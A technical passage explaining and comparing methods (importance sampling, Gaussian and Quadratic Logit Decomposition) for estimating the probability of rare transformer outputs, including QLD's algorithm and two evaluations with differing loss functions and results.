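ITGIS and a fitted distribution respond very differently to errors in the contributions. Suppose someone overestimates every contribution in the same illustration, counting each 1 as a 2. A distribution built from these contributions puts the total at 15 or more whenever 8 or more positions contribute. It gives the target a probability of 0.0078, about 220,000 times too high, and more samples of the input won't change that.

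ITGIS with the doubled scores, at the same temperature, would make each position add 1 with probability 0.9, so the average score under $q$ would be 27. Almost every run would trigger the target, but nearly all of the target's probability under the original distribution comes from scores of 15 and 16, which $q$ hardly ever produces. The estimate would still be correct on average, but this extreme under-coverage would make it at least a few hundred times too low in about six out of seven repetitions with 65,536 runs each.

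So reweighting turns a bias into variance. This helps because better scores or more compute can reduce variance, and a tester can check whether the estimate changes between repetitions. It helps less if all the repetitions the tester can run give the same wrong number, or if they all return zero, as Parulekar and Liu often observed for the rarest tokens.

### Why a transformer's logits are not additive

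The simplest obstacle to additivity is an interaction between two tokens. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model whose target logit is high only when the last two input tokens are the same. Suppose each of these tokens is one of 1,000 equally likely words, and the target's logit is 10 when they match and 0 otherwise. Every word has the same average effect on the logit, so the best additive approximation is a constant, 0.01. If the model outputs the target only when its logit is above 5, the additive approximation gives the target a probability of zero, while the true probability is one in a thousand. ITGIS gives every word the same score, so it reduces to naive sampling, which is good enough for a probability of one in a thousand but useless for one in a billion. MHIS scores whole inputs, so it can favour the matching pairs.

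Attention, the step in which a transformer combines information from different positions, creates interactions between all the tokens at once. Each position supplies a vector, and the output is a weighted average of these vectors. The softmax function makes the weights add up to 1, so a token that gets more weight leaves less for the others. Suppose one of ten positions holds a token with value 10 and the rest have value 0. With equal weights, that token contributes 1 to the average. If one of the other tokens is replaced with one that gets eight times as much weight as each of the others, the first token's contribution falls to $10/17\approx0.59$, although that token hasn't changed.

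Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) prove in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* that a transformer can't be additive unless its output is constant or depends only on the first token. Their proof considers inputs that repeat one token. Attention averages identical vectors, so the output stays the same as the input gets longer, while an additive model would add the token's weight each time. They also trained standard transformers on artificial data in which the log odds between two classes (the difference between two logits) were a sum of word weights. The transformers' outputs stayed almost constant as the word "perfect" was repeated more times. Simple fully connected networks learned the sum well.

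However, the proof doesn't rule out a nearly additive logit in the test bed, where inputs have a fixed length of, say, 33 tokens. It relies on varying the input length, which Wu and Hilton keep fixed, and it leaves out positional embeddings, the vectors that encode each token's position. At a fixed length, an attention layer whose weights never depend on the tokens would produce an exactly additive output. How close the logit is to additive depends on how much the attention weights change from input to input, and on how the nonlinear layers after the attention transform its output.

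The final rescaling step adds one more interaction between tokens. Parulekar and Liu write the logits as $\text{LayerNorm}(a)\,W_U$, where LayerNorm divides by the spread of the entries of $a$. Suppose one token adds a vector of length 3 to the activation and another adds a perpendicular vector of length 4. After rescaling to length 1, the activation has a component of 1 in the first token's direction when that token is alone, but 3/5 when both are present. The logits therefore wouldn't be additive even if the earlier layers summed the tokens' contributions perfectly.

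Finally, the target's logit has to be higher than every other token's. If all the logits were additive, the target's lead over any one competitor would be additive too, but its lead over the highest competitor generally would not, because different inputs have different highest competitors. ITGIS leaves the competitors out of its scores, so an input token that raises all logits equally gets a high score without making the target any more likely to be the output, and reweighting has to correct for the unhelpful tilt toward that token. Additive logits would still give an upper bound on the probability of the output, because the target can't lead all its competitors more often than it leads any particular one. The bound would be the tail probability of a single pairwise lead, which the saddlepoint formula can approximate.

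## How does Quadratic Logit Decomposition work?

Besides GLD, Wu and Hilton tested one other activation extrapolation method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD). Like the position-by-position saddlepoint calculation, QLD estimates the probability of a rare event by combining more common events that occurred separately in the sample. But it doesn't need the logits to be additive across input tokens, because it divides the activation instead of the input. The logits are the activation multiplied by a fixed matrix, so if the activation is the sum of two vectors, every logit is exactly the sum of their contributions. However, QLD assumes that the two vectors vary independently, which is doubtful.

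QLD came out of a failed attempt to model the logits as Gaussian. Hilton recalls that the body of the fitted distribution predicted its tails poorly. In a Gaussian model, uncorrelated parts are independent, so one can split the distribution into two such parts and recombine them freely. QLD keeps this split but uses sampled values in place of the Gaussian.

### The algorithm

For a given target token $t$, QLD works as follows.

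1. **Collect activations.** Run the model on $n$ random inputs and record the activation $v$ for each. In the experiments $n=2^{16}=65{,}536$, and each activation has 512 numbers.
2. **Whiten them.** Compute the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the activations, find a matrix $A$ with $AA^\top=\Sigma$, and replace each activation by $u=A^{-1}(v-\mu)$. Every coordinate of $u$ has mean 0 and variance 1, and the coordinates are uncorrelated.
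3. **Choose a direction.** Pick a vector $d$ of length 1 in the whitened space. Each target token gets its own $d$.
4. **Split each activation.** Let $a=(d\cdot u)\,d$ be the part along $d$, and let $b=u-a$ be the remainder.
5. **Pair the parts.** Combine every $a$ with every $b$, including those from different inputs. This gives $n^2$ synthetic activations $a^{(i)}+b^{(j)}$.
6. **Count.** Report the share of synthetic activations that lie in the acceptance region $S$, where the target token has the highest logit:

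$$\frac{1}{n^2}\,\Bigl|\bigl\{(i,j):\ a^{(i)}+b^{(j)}\in S\bigr\}\Bigr|$$

"Quadratic" refers to the $n^2$ pairs in step 5. From 65,536 model runs, QLD makes about 4.3 billion synthetic activations, so its smallest nonzero estimate is $2.3\times10^{-10}$. Another reason Wu gives for the budget of $2^{16}$ model runs is that its square is large enough to cover targets down to $10^{-9}$.

QLD splits an activation by direction in activation space, not by input position. Both $a$ and $b$ depend on the whole input, so they can be dependent even when the input tokens are independent. A synthetic activation takes its $a$ from one input and its $b$ from another, so there may be no input that produces the combination. Parulekar and Liu regard this as a fundamental limitation of methods that work in activation space. But QLD, like GLD, works for any input distribution that one can sample from, as ARC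 notes.

Whitening is there to make $a$ and $b$ uncorrelated. The raw coordinates of an activation are correlated with each other, so two perpendicular parts of a raw activation would usually be correlated too. After whitening, the components along any two perpendicular directions have zero correlation in the sample. That is weaker than independence, because correlation only measures linear relationships. (Wu's pseudocode also adds a small constant to the diagonal of $\Sigma$. This is needed because LayerNorm, the final rescaling step, subtracts the average of the vector's entries. That leaves one direction in which the activations never vary, so $\Sigma$ has no inverse.)

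A slide presentation by Wu and Hilton shows a simpler version that splits the vector of all 48,262 logits along an "important" direction, without whitening. Hilton points out that working with the activation instead is roughly equivalent and involves far fewer dimensions.

Wu describes QLD's fitted distribution as the distribution of a sum of two independent discrete random variables. One takes each of the $n$ sampled values of $a$ with probability $1/n$, and the other does the same with the sampled values of $b$. So QLD uses only the sampled values of $a$ and $b$, and extrapolates only by combining them in new ways. GLD, in contrast, extends a curve past the largest value in the sample.

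### A small example

Suppose the whitened activation has only two coordinates, the first along $d$, so that $a$ and $b$ are single numbers. Three other tokens, X, Y and Z, compete with the target. The target's lead over each of them (its logit minus theirs) is

$$L_X=a+b-4,\qquad L_Y=a-b-4,\qquad L_Z=10-a.$$

The model outputs the target when all three leads are positive, which means that $a$ lies between $4+|b|$ and 10. The sample contains one input with $a=4.6$ and $b=1.9$. Its $a$ is unusually high but still below the 5.9 required for that $b$, so the model outputs another token. A second input, with $a=-0.7$ and $b=0.2$, also fails because its $a$ is far too low. Combining the first input's $a$ with the second input's $b$ gives the synthetic activation $(4.6,\,0.2)$. The lower limit on $a$ is now 4.2, so this activation is in the acceptance region even though neither input produced the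 target.

This is evidence that the target can occur only if high values of $a$ actually occur together with values of $b$ near zero. QLD assumes that they do, as often as they would if $a$ and $b$ were independent.

### Counting 4.3 billion pairs without visiting them

The shape of the acceptance region makes it unnecessary to check every pair separately, which would mean comparing 48,262 logits 4.3 billion times for each target token.

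In whitened coordinates, the target's lead over token $i$ is

$$L_i(u)=g_i\cdot u+h_i,$$

where $h_i$ is the average lead and $g_i=A^\top(w_t-w_i)$, with $w_t$ and $w_i$ the columns of the unembedding matrix for the two tokens. The activations with $L_i(u)>0$ are those on one side of a flat boundary, a half-space. The acceptance region is the overlap of 48,261 half-spaces, one for each competitor.

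An overlap of half-spaces is convex, meaning that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. At any point between two activations that both produce the target, the target's lead over each competitor is a weighted average of two positive numbers, so it is positive too.

Now hold one remainder $b^{(j)}$ fixed and vary the amount $s$ of $d$ added to it. The points $s\,d+b^{(j)}$ form a straight line, and a straight line can only cross a convex region in a single unbroken stretch. So for each $b^{(j)}$ there is one interval $[\ell_j,r_j]$ of values of $s$ for which the target wins. (The interval can also be empty, or unlimited on one side.) Each competitor gives one inequality,

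$$(g_i\cdot d)\,s+(g_i\cdot b^{(j)}+h_i)>0,$$

which is a lower limit on $s$ if $g_i\cdot d$ is positive and an upper limit if it is negative. The highest of the lower limits is $\ell_j$ and the lowest of the upper limits is $r_j$.

Finally, QLD counts how many of the sampled $a$ values fall in each interval. It sorts the $a$ values once and then finds the two ends of each interval by binary search, which repeatedly halves the list. With 65,536 values, each search takes 16 steps, so all the searches take about 2.1 million steps. This gives exactly the same result as checking all 4.3 billion pairs. Wu says running the model on the $n$ inputs accounts for most of the computation.

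The method divides the 512 dimensions into 1 and 511 so that the sorting trick works. Wu notes that any other division would also give a valid estimator, and that dividing into $k$ parts would give $n^k$ synthetic activations. But if $a$ had two or more dimensions, its winning values would form a region instead of an interval, and a sorted list would not be enough to count them.

### Choosing the direction

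Wu and Hilton take $d$ to be the direction of the shortest vector in the acceptance region, which they call the shortest accepting vector. Length is measured in whitened space, so it counts standard deviations from the average activation. In the example with tokens X, Y and Z, the shortest accepting vector is $(4,0)$, so the closest point where the target has the largest logit is four standard deviations from the mean.

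If the whitened activations were Gaussian, their density at $u$ would be proportional to $e^{-|u|^2/2}$, so the shortest accepting vector would be the most likely activation given that the model output the target. QLD uses this Gaussian assumption only to choose the direction $d$. If the activations are not Gaussian, $d$ may be a poor choice, but this doesn't by itself bias the estimate.

Finding the vector exactly is a minimisation problem with 48,261 constraints. Wu and Hilton approximate it by repeated projection. Starting from some point $u$, the procedure picks a competitor that beats the target there and moves $u$ to the nearest point at which the two tie:

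$$u\ \leftarrow\ u-\frac{L_i(u)}{|g_i|^2}\,g_i$$

This can put the target behind another competitor, so the procedure repeats the step with whichever constraints are still violated. When convex sets overlap, repeated projections like these converge to a point in the overlap. That point may not be the closest one to the origin, so the procedure also shrinks $u$ towards the origin along the way. The experiments used 200 repetitions.

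In the two-coordinate example, the procedure starts at the origin, where the target's logit is 4 below X's. Projecting onto the boundary with X gives $(2,2)$, where the target's logit is 4 below Y's. Projecting that point onto the boundary with Y gives $(4,0)$, which satisfies every constraint. Two steps are enough because the two boundaries happen to be perpendicular.

Wu and Hilton chose the direction of the shortest accepting vector after experimenting with several directions. One alternative was the target's own column of the unembedding matrix, expressed in whitened coordinates. The target's logit rises fastest in that direction, but the competitors' logits may rise as well. Another candidate was the mean of a standard Gaussian vector restricted to the acceptance region, whereas the shortest accepting vector is the most likely point in that region.

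### How many samples the pairing saves

Pairing helps only if both parts contribute to the output. Wu and Hilton illustrate this with three cases, which are easiest to follow if $a$ and $b$ are single numbers drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. Suppose the model outputs the target when $\alpha a+\beta b\ge s$, where the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ determine how much each part matters.

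The weighted sum has variance $\alpha^2+\beta^2$, so the target's probability is roughly

$$p\approx\exp\!\left(-\frac{s^2}{2(\alpha^2+\beta^2)}\right).$$

The largest of $n$ standard normal values is about $\sqrt{2\ln n}$. QLD pairs everything with everything, so the best pair it has is the largest $a$ with the largest $b$, and its score is about $(\alpha+\beta)\sqrt{2\ln n}$. Setting this equal to $s$ gives the number of samples at which QLD starts to find hits:

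$$n\approx p^{-(\alpha^2+\beta^2)/(\alpha+\beta)^2}$$

| Dependence on the two parts | Samples needed | At $p=10^{-8}$ |
|---|---|---|
| No split: only one part matters | $p^{-1}$ | 100 million |
| Uneven split: weights 1 and 2 | $p^{-5/9}$ | about 28,000 |
| Even split: equal weights | $p^{-1/2}$ | 10,000 |

Without a split, QLD needs as many samples as naive sampling. If only $a$ matters, each $a^{(i)}$ produces the target with every $b^{(j)}$ or with none, so the share of successful pairs equals the share of successful samples. The $n^2$ pairs then give no more information than the $n$ samples.

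An even split requires the fewest samples. At $10^{-8}$, a moderate imbalance, with weights of 1 and 2, raises the requirement by a factor of less than three, but a severe one, with weights of 1 and 9, raises it to about 3.6 million samples. At $10^{-9}$, even weights of 1 and 2 require 100,000 samples, more than the 65,536 available.

By the same argument, dividing into three equally important parts would reduce the exponent to 1/3, so a probability of $10^{-8}$ would take only about 460 samples. That is fewer than the 512 dimensions, so it wouldn't be enough to estimate the covariance matrix for whitening. All three parts would also have to be independent of one another, which is a stronger assumption.

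These formulas ignore constant factors, and they describe when the first hits appear, not when the estimate becomes accurate. With an even split, $p=10^{-8}$ and 10,000 samples, the expected number of successful pairs is 1, but the chance of getting at least one is about 27%. The chance would be 63% with 100 million independent samples, which would also give one hit on average.

### Why $n^2$ pairs are worth less than $n^2$ samples

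The gap between 27% and 63% arises because the pairs are not independent. Each value of $a$ appears in $n$ of them. If one sampled $a$ is very large, it gives hits with many different remainders, and if none is large enough, every pair fails. Hits therefore cluster, and their number varies much more between samples of inputs than it would if the pairs were independent.

The size of the effect can be calculated. Let $\zeta$ be the probability that two pairs sharing one member both succeed. When the two parts matter equally, the relative variance of QLD's estimate (its variance divided by $p^2$) is approximately

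$$\frac{1}{n^2p}+\frac{2\zeta}{np^2}.$$

The first term is the relative variance that $n^2$ independent samples would have. The second comes from the sharing.

For an even split with $p=10^{-8}$ and the experimental budget of 65,536 samples, $\zeta$ is about $8.9\times10^{-12}$. On average, 43 of the 4.3 billion pairs succeed. But when one pair succeeds, an average of 58 other pairs with the same $a$ also succeed, and another 58 with the same $b$. The first term of the formula is 0.023 and the second is 2.7, so the estimate has a standard error of 165%, compared with 15% for the same number of independent samples.

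By that measure, QLD's 65,536 runs are equivalent to about 37 million independent ones. This is still a 560-fold gain, in a case that satisfies both of the method's assumptions perfectly. But an individual QLD estimate near $10^{-8}$ can easily be wrong by a factor of a few even when independence holds. Because the errors come in clumps, most estimates will be somewhat too low and a few will be much too high.

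### Independence and an even split

For QLD to perform well, Wu and Hilton require $a$ and $b$ to be approximately independent, which keeps the bias low. Both must also contribute about equally to the output, which keeps the variance low.

As the number of samples grows, QLD's estimate approaches the probability that an $a$ from one random input and a $b$ from another, unrelated input jointly produce the target. This is the true probability if the two parts are independent, which is the first requirement. Otherwise, the estimate can be far too high or too low. Suppose the target needs an $a$ and a $b$ that each occur on one input in 10,000. QLD's estimate will be around $10^{-8}$. But the true probability is $10^{-4}$ if both occur on the same inputs, and zero if they never occur together. On the test bed, Parulekar and Liu found that the bias was mainly towards overestimation.

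The second requirement is hard to meet because $a$ has one dimension and $b$ has 511. Whitening gives every direction the same variance, so $b$ accounts for 511/512 of the total. If $d$ were chosen at random, $a$ would have almost no effect on which token has the largest logit, and QLD would be little better than naive sampling. For $a$ and $b$ to matter about equally, $d$ must have an unusually large influence on the target. The shortest accepting vector is an obvious candidate, because no other direction produces the target within so few standard deviations of the mean.

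But this choice can give $a$ too much influence. If only one competitor matters, the acceptance region is a single half-space, and the shortest accepting vector is perpendicular to its boundary. The remainder $b$ is then parallel to the boundary and doesn't affect the target's lead, so $a$ alone determines whether the target wins, and QLD reduces to naive sampling. This would happen even in the table's ideal case, where the target wins when $a+b$ is large enough. The even split there depends on dividing the activation along the two original axes, but the shortest accepting vector points along the diagonal between them. Using it as $d$ would raise the number of samples needed at a probability of $10^{-8}$ from 10,000 to 100 million.

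With several competitors, $b$ can affect whether an activation is accepted, but only if $a$ is at least $r$, the length of the shortest accepting vector. The acceptance region is convex, so it contains the line segment from the shortest accepting vector to any other accepted activation. If that activation extended less than $r$ along $d$, points near the start of the segment would be less than $r$ from the origin, which contradicts the definition of $r$. QLD therefore returns zero unless at least one sampled $a$ is at least $r$.

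The example with X, Y and Z shows how many runs this can require. If both coordinates are independent and normal, the true probability of the target is $5.5\times10^{-6}$, and naive sampling would need about 180,000 runs to see it once. QLD needs an $a$ of at least 4, which takes about 32,000 runs. Turning $d$ by 45 degrees, to point straight at the boundary with X, would make the split even. The target would then win whenever both parts exceeded 2.83, and about 430 runs would be enough. With more competitors, the outcome depends more on $b$ and less on $a$, but the shift is slow. If eight equally strong competitors lay in eight perpendicular directions and the target's probability were $10^{-8}$, the average value of $a$ among accepted activations would be about 5.0, while the largest value in a normal sample of 65,536 is usually only a little above 4.2.

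QLD seems to do better on real activations than in these Gaussian examples. Parulekar and Liu report that QLD, unlike ITGIS and MHIS, avoids estimates of zero. If the computed vector is close to the shortest one, the sampled values of $a$ must regularly reach $r$. Either $r is small for most of these tokens, and whether the model outputs them depends largely on $b$, or $a$ has heavier tails than a normal distribution. In the second case, QLD benefits from using the sampled values of $a$ instead of a fitted Gaussian.

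## How accurate are these estimators when the true probabilities are known?

Two evaluations have compared these estimators with the reference probabilities, and they rank QLD and importance sampling in opposite orders. Wu and Hilton found both importance sampling methods more accurate than QLD, and QLD more accurate than GLD. In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu retested all of these except GLD on the same test bed and found QLD much more accurate than importance sampling. The main difference is that Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates to fit the reference probabilities before scoring them, while Parulekar and Liu scored the raw estimates.

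### Itakura–Saito loss

Ordinary squared error doesn't work for probabilities that span four orders of magnitude. An estimate of $10^{-7}$ for a target at $10^{-9}$ would count about as much as a 1% error on a target at $10^{-5}$. Wu and Hilton instead used the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio of the true probability $p$ to the estimate $\hat p$:

$$D(p,\hat p)=\frac{p}{\hat p}-\ln\frac{p}{\hat p}-1$$

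An exact estimate scores 0. With a tenfold overestimate the ratio is 0.1, and the loss is $0.1+2.30-1=1.40$. With a tenfold underestimate the ratio is 10, and the loss is $10-2.30-1=6.70$. The gap widens quickly for larger errors, because the loss grows only logarithmically for overestimates but almost in proportion to the error for underestimates. A thousandfold overestimate scores 5.9 and a thousandfold underestimate scores 992. (ARC's summary swaps the two quantities in the formula, which would punish overestimates more heavily instead.)

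The loss is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that reporting one's honest probability minimises the expected loss. Suppose a tester thinks a target's probability is equally likely to be $10^{-5}$ or $10^{-9}$. The chance that the next random input produces the target is then about $5\times10^{-6}$, and that answer minimises the expected Itakura–Saito loss. Squared error between logarithms, which Wu and Hilton used as a secondary check, isn't proper. The answer that minimises its expected value is $10^{-7}$, which is 50 times lower.

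By the same reasoning, the best single estimate for all targets is the average of their true probabilities. If the targets were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-5}$, that average would be $1.1\times10^{-6}$ and the mean loss would be 2.4. An estimator with a mean loss of about 2.4 therefore does no better than using that average for every target.

### The fit before scoring

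An estimate of zero has an infinite Itakura–Saito loss, however rare the target, and a single one makes a method's average infinite. The methods often returned zero, so Wu and Hilton first passed every estimate $x$ through the transformation

$$x\mapsto ax^c+b.$$

They chose $a$, $b$ and $c$ to minimise the loss, separately for each method and input distribution. This fit uses the reference probabilities, so they used leave-one-out scoring. They scored each target with constants fitted to all the other targets (usually 255), so that its own reference probability did not affect the constants.

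Besides removing zeros, this transformation can correct systematic errors. If an estimator is always exactly a thousand times too high, setting $a=0.001$ makes it perfect. If its errors grow steadily with rarity, the exponent $c$ can compensate. The constant $b$ turns every zero into the same positive number, roughly the average probability of the targets for which the estimator returned zero. Zeros are then informative, because a target that the estimator fails to find is probably one of the rarer ones.

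As ARC notes, the fit also lets the best constant stand in for naive sampling, because it would turn naive sampling's many zeros into $b$.

### Wu and Hilton's scores

The table gives the average Itakura–Saito loss over the eight input distributions, after the fit. Lower is better.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
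| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

GLD removes 3% to 5% of the constant prediction's loss, QLD 18% to 32%, ITGIS 27% to 45% and MHIS 36% to 44%. GLD's extrapolated normal curve therefore gives almost no information about which targets are rarer than others. QLD gives some, and the importance sampling methods, ITGIS and MHIS, give more.

None of these scores is good in absolute terms. The lowest in the table, 1.37 for ITGIS on the 1-layer model, is what an estimator would get if every estimate were 9.6 times too high or 3.7 times too low. QLD's 2.09 on the 2-layer model is equivalent to every estimate being 21 times too high or 4.6 times too low. These errors remain after the estimates have been fitted to the true probabilities of similar targets.

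### A loss that allows estimates of zero

To score raw estimates, without a fit that a tester couldn't make in practice, Parulekar and Liu needed a loss that stays finite at zero. Their Shifted-Power Bregman (SPB) loss for a single target is

$$p^{\alpha-2}\int_p^{\hat p}\frac{t-p}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt.$$

The integral runs from the true probability to the estimate and adds up a cost along the way. Dividing by $(t+\varepsilon)^\alpha$ makes the cost higher near zero, so a larger $\alpha$ makes underestimates more expensive relative to overestimates. The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the total finite when the estimate is zero. The factor in front makes the loss depend almost entirely on the ratio between estimate and truth, so that a tenfold error counts about the same at $10^{-5}$ as at $10^{-9}$. (An optional further factor, $p^{-\gamma}$, gives rarer targets more weight. All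 the SPB scores quoted below use $\gamma=0$.)

With $\alpha=2$ and $\varepsilon=0$, SPB is the Itakura–Saito loss. With $\alpha=1.5$, it penalizes overestimates and underestimates almost equally. If $\varepsilon$ is ignored, an error by a factor of $m$ in either direction gives a loss of $2\sqrt m+2/\sqrt m-4$.

| Size of error | Itakura–Saito, too high | Itakura–Saito, too low | SPB with $\alpha=1.5$, either way |
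|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| 10 times | 1.40 | 6.70 | 2.96 |
| 100 times | 3.62 | 94.4 | 16.2 |
| 1,000 times | 5.91 | 992 | 59.3 |
| Estimate of zero | – | infinite | 30 to 3,400 |

The last entry is a range because the penalty for an estimate of zero depends on the target's true probability. With $\varepsilon = 3.5\times10^{-12}$, the value Parulekar and Liu used for these scores, the penalty is 30 when the true probability is $10^{-9}$, about 330 at $10^{-7}$ and about 3,400 at $10^{-5}$. For moderate errors, by contrast, SPB is nearly scale-neutral.

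### The correction to QLD's code

Before running the comparison, Parulekar and Liu fixed a sign error in the public QLD code. QLD finds the shortest accepting vector through repeated projections, each of which ends at a tie between the target and a competitor. The code was supposed to ignore a competitor whose lead was smaller than a tiny tolerance, but it instead treated a competitor as ahead even when the target was tied with it or slightly ahead. As a result, a constraint that the search had just satisfied still counted as violated.

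Wu and Hilton had noted minor tolerance bugs. Parulekar and Liu say that the corrected QLD code scores better than the published results, so the QLD row in the table above probably understates the method's performance somewhat. The correction can't account for most of the reversal, because the raw scores of ITGIS and MHIS changed the ranking. Those two methods don't use the QLD code, and Parulekar and Liu ran them with the temperatures that Wu and Hilton had tuned.

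### Scores for the raw estimates

With near-symmetric costs ($\alpha=1.5$), the average losses were:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 |
| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 |
| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 |

There are 24 combinations of model and input distribution. QLD beat both importance sampling methods in 22 of them, and lost only to ITGIS on *icl* for the 1- and 2-layer models. (GA-AMLS, the new estimator that Parulekar and Liu propose, had a lower average than QLD on all three models, though only slightly on the 2-layer one.)

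Scores vary a lot between input distributions. ARC reported the same of the fitted scores. This table averages the raw scores over the three models:

| Input distribution | QLD | ITGIS | MHIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| *hex* | 55 | 1,067 | 188 |
| *camel* (Python) | 103 | 478 | 925 |
| *colon* (Python) | 47 | 534 | 213 |
| *if* (Python) | 43 | 324 | 251 |
| *caps* | 66 | 475 | 720 |
| *english* | 21 | 227 | 402 |
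| *spanish* | 69 | 226 | 621 |
| *icl* | 44 | 335 | 118 |

QLD's error is nearly five times as high on its worst distribution as on its best. Of the importance sampling methods, ITGIS does worst on *hex* and MHIS on *camel*. QLD's error averages 62 on the four development distributions (the first four rows) and 50 on the four that Wu and Hilton held back, so there is no sign that they tuned it to the development set.

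### Why the ranking reverses

The ranking reverses because the fit is left out, not because the new loss function is more lenient towards overestimates or harsher on underestimates. Parulekar and Liu also scored the raw estimates with $\alpha=2$, which is the Itakura–Saito loss apart from a tiny $\varepsilon$, and QLD still won on every model, by a much larger margin than under the new loss. Its average losses were 7.9, 2,017 and 857, while the importance sampling methods' averages ranged from about 84,000 to 540,000.

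Two invented estimators show how this can happen. One is exact for every target above $10^{-7}$ and returns zero for anything rarer. The other answers $10^{-5}$ for every target and so knows nothing about any of them. Suppose the targets are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-5}$:

| Estimator | Itakura–Saito loss after the fit | Raw SPB loss ($\alpha=1.5$) | Raw SPB loss, zeros replaced by $10^{-8}$ |
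|---|---|---|---|
| Exact above $10^{-7}$, zero below | 0.4 | 64 | 0.5 |
| Always $10^{-5}$ | 2.4 | 39 | 39 |

After the fit, the estimator that is exact half the time scores much better than the uninformative one. Without the fit, the uninformative estimator scores better, because it only overestimates, by a factor of at most 10,000, while the other receives a heavy penalty for every zero. The last column shows that replacing zeros with $10^{-8}$ is enough to reverse this. Choosing that value requires only a rough idea of how rare the targets are, not reference probabilities.

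ITGIS and MHIS often return zero for the rarest targets, but this can't fully explain their high average losses. A zero gives a loss of at most about 330 for a target below $10^{-7}$, and many of the averages exceed that. The two methods probably also returned zero, or values small enough to score like zero, for many of the more common targets. An estimator that always returned zero would average roughly 600 on this benchmark. ITGIS averaged 707 on the 4-layer model, so its raw estimates there were about as useful as no estimate. Yet after Wu and Hilton's fit, ITGIS beat the best constant on that model by 27%, and also beat QLD, so its raw estimates must have contained information about which targets were rarer, even where they were far too low.

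The penalty for estimating zero also depends on $\varepsilon$. For $\alpha=1.5$, making $\varepsilon$ a hundred times larger reduces the penalty about tenfold. Parulekar and Liu varied $\varepsilon$ over four orders of magnitude and found that the losses of ITGIS and MHIS fell steeply as it grew, which changed their position relative to the other methods at the largest values. The losses of 443 for ITGIS and 54 for QLD therefore don't mean that ITGIS is eight times less accurate.

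QLD must also have given at least one estimate of zero on *hex* with the 2-layer model, although Parulekar and Liu describe it as avoiding zeros completely. Nearly all of its average score of 2,017 on that model comes from *hex*, where it scored about 14,600. QLD's smallest nonzero estimate is $2.3\times10^{-10}$, so a nonzero estimate can be at most 43,000 times too low for any target in the test. To average 14,600 without any zeros, at least a third of the *hex* targets would have to be close to that limit. The near-symmetric score on *hex* would then be at least 140, but it was 66.

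### How accurate QLD is without the fit

QLD beats importance sampling on raw scores but is still not accurate. Its average losses of 47 to 67 are what an estimator would get if every estimate were wrong by a factor of about 650 to 1,300. The worst targets weigh heavily in these averages, so the typical error may be smaller. Even so, guessing $10^{-7}$ for every target would do better. That guess would never be wrong by more than a factor of 100, and its loss would be at most about 16 on any target and about 5 on average, given how the targets are spread.

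QLD with $\alpha=2$ also does worse than the best constant under the Itakura–Saito loss, which penalizes overestimates much less heavily. Its loss was between 3.1 and 6.2 in 16 of the 24 combinations of model and distribution, equivalent to uniform overestimates by factors of about 60 to 1,300, and it was higher in the other eight. The best constant averages about 2.5 or 2.6.

The comparison with a constant is a little unfair to QLD, because choosing $10^{-7}$ requires knowing that the targets lie between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, and QLD doesn't use that information. QLD's estimates also distinguish between targets, because otherwise the fit couldn't have brought its loss so far below the constant's. But a tester who relied on a raw QLD estimate would usually think the output was much more common than it is.

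The errors are largest for the rarest targets. For targets with a reference probability below about $5\times10^{-9}$, QLD's near-symmetric loss was 139, 108 and 95 on the 1-, 2- and 4-layer models. For those above about $5\times10^{-7}$, it was 14, 15 and 10. Parulekar and Liu attribute this to the independence assumption, which they say leads to more overestimation as targets get rarer.

They also ran QLD five times on each of 264 targets. In each combination of model and distribution tested, the median target's standard deviation between runs was at most 0.04 in the base-10 logarithm of the estimate, or about 10%. The errors varied much more between targets, with a standard deviation of 0.6 to 1.8, or factors of 4 to 63. Rerunning QLD would therefore usually not reveal a wrong estimate. This check probably understates the random error, because the runs appear to have reused one stored set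 of activations. If so, only the search for the direction $d$ could vary between runs. A fresh set of 65,536 inputs would change the extreme values of $a$ and $b$, on which the estimate mostly depends.

### Which evaluation is closer to practice

Wu and Hilton's evaluation measures how informative an estimator is about the probability of one target when the true probabilities of hundreds of similar targets are known. This suits research on which signals in a network predict rare outputs. It is a poor guide to what a tester would get from running the method once on an output of unknown probability, because measuring the comparison targets by brute force takes billions of model runs. A tester with enough compute for that could measure the new target the same way.

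Fitting to more common tokens would take less compute. Ordinary sampling can measure tokens with probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-3}$, and both pairs of researchers used such tokens to tune their methods. A tester could fit $a$, $b$ and $c$ to these tokens and apply the result to rarer outputs, but this would add a second extrapolation to the first. Because QLD's overestimates grow with rarity, the correction would probably be too small, unless that growth happened to follow the power law that $c$ can represent. Neither evaluation tested this approach.

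Raw scoring evaluates the estimates a tester would actually have, except in how it treats zeros. A competent tester who got zero from ITGIS would conclude that the search had failed, not that the output was impossible, and would either try another method or assume some upper limit. SPB treats the zero as a literal estimate and penalizes it. This is reasonable if an automated system acts on the number, but it exaggerates the harm if a person reads it.

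Parulekar and Liu recommend an $\alpha$ of 1.5 for comparing methods, 1.7 to 2.2 for product safety, and 3 to 6 for audits of catastrophic risk, where a missed danger is much worse than a false alarm. They see QLD's overestimates as a useful hedge in such audits. But when $\alpha$ is above 2, the loss from an overestimate is bounded. For $\alpha=4$ the bound is one sixth, while a tenfold underestimate has a loss of about 280. An estimator that declared every output certain would therefore have a loss of at most one sixth per target. An exact estimate would still have zero loss, so the loss remains proper. But it barely distinguishes an estimator that slightly overestimates from one that always raises the alarm, so a good score at high $\alpha$ is weak evidence that an estimator is useful for deciding which outputs to worry about.

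### Noise in the reference probabilities

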